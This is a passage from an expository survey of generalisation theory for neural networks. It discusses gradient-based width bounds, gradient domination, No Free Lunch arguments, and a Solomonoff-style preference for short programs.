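The width depends strongly on how the gradients of different examples vary together. For a network with 11 million weights and 50,000 examples, gradients of length at most 1 that varied freely would give a width of about 740,000. If all the stacked vectors lay in a space of 1,000 dimensions, the width would be at most 32. Banerjee and colleagues cite experiments in which the gradients of large networks had few large entries or stayed close to a low-dimensional space, which gives some reason to expect small widths. They also show that the Gaussian width of the last hidden layer's output controls the width for a single example. The bound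 therefore depends again on the complexity of the learned representation, which a narrow last hidden layer helps to keep small.

Gradient domination was checked along the training paths of three kinds of network. With α = 1, a constant below 5 was enough for all of them. With α = 2, a constant below 1 was enough for some, but ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 needed more than 100. These checks cover only the weights that training visited, while the theorem needs the condition to hold for all weights in Θ.

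The choice of Θ brings back the problem of random labels. If weights fit the training sample perfectly but do badly on new data, their sample gradient is close to zero, while gradient domination implies that their expected gradient is large. No valid uniform bound on the difference between the two gradients can therefore be small if Θ contains such weights. The approach still needs an argument that training stays in a region without them, but it adds another way to describe that region, one that fits the observation that gradients are simple.

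### Why size alone cannot explain generalisation

In September 2026, Ebtekar and colleagues argued that even a tight complexity bound would leave open the central question of why a network's class contains functions that suit images or language. The size of a class does not determine which functions it contains, as their example with arithmetic modulo 19 illustrates.

The starting point is a counting argument known as a No Free Lunch theorem. Suppose an unknown function assigns one of k values to each of N inputs, and a learner has seen the values for m of them. Among the functions that fit those m values, equal numbers assign each of the k values to any given unseen input. If all functions are equally plausible, the observed values give no information about the unseen ones. Experience with earlier problems does not help, because predicting the next problem from the earlier ones is itself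 a learning problem of the same kind. Any learner that beats chance must therefore begin with a preference that did not come from data.

Rademacher complexity does not supply this preference, since adding a fixed function to every member of a class leaves it unchanged. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the other standard tools have the same property. The VC dimension of a class does not change if every classifier's two labels are swapped on the same fixed set of inputs. Bounds based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions over models do not change if the same invertible map is applied to both. Bounds based on the stability of an algorithm depend on how much its output changes when one training example changes, not on what the output is.

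They propose a preference for short programs, in a form that goes back to Ray Solomonoff in 1964. The ideal predictor averages the predictions of all programs, giving shorter ones more weight. In their version, the programs can also consult all existing information, such as software libraries and stored data. This addresses the objection that a program's length depends on the programming language.

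Their main theorem shows that the ideal predictor's total logarithmic loss on a sequence of bits exceeds any rival's by at most the information about the sequence that is in the rival's code but not in the existing data, plus a constant. For example, if the rival's code contains 1,000 bits of such information and the sequence is a million bits long, the average excess is at most 0.001 per bit, apart from the constant.

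The argument is convincing about what complexity bounds leave out, but it does not make them redundant. If a network has a training error of 2%, a small, valid bound on the gap between training error and error on new data would be enough to explain why the latter is also low, even without explaining why the class contains a good function. The theory of short programs has no practical replacement for that bound, because no computer can run the ideal predictor and its guarantee holds for the logarithmic loss but not for the number of errors. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a sequence on which the ideal predictor gets every bit wrong, although either "always 0" or "always 1" would be right at least half the time.

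The link to actual networks is also tentative. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that, in wide feedforward networks, functions that a much narrower network can compute take up a disproportionately large share of the possible weights. Random search among the weights that fit the data is then more likely to find such a function. This would explain a bias towards simple functions without assuming any limit on norms. Nobody has yet shown that the result extends to all short programs, or what it implies for the optimisation methods that engineers use.
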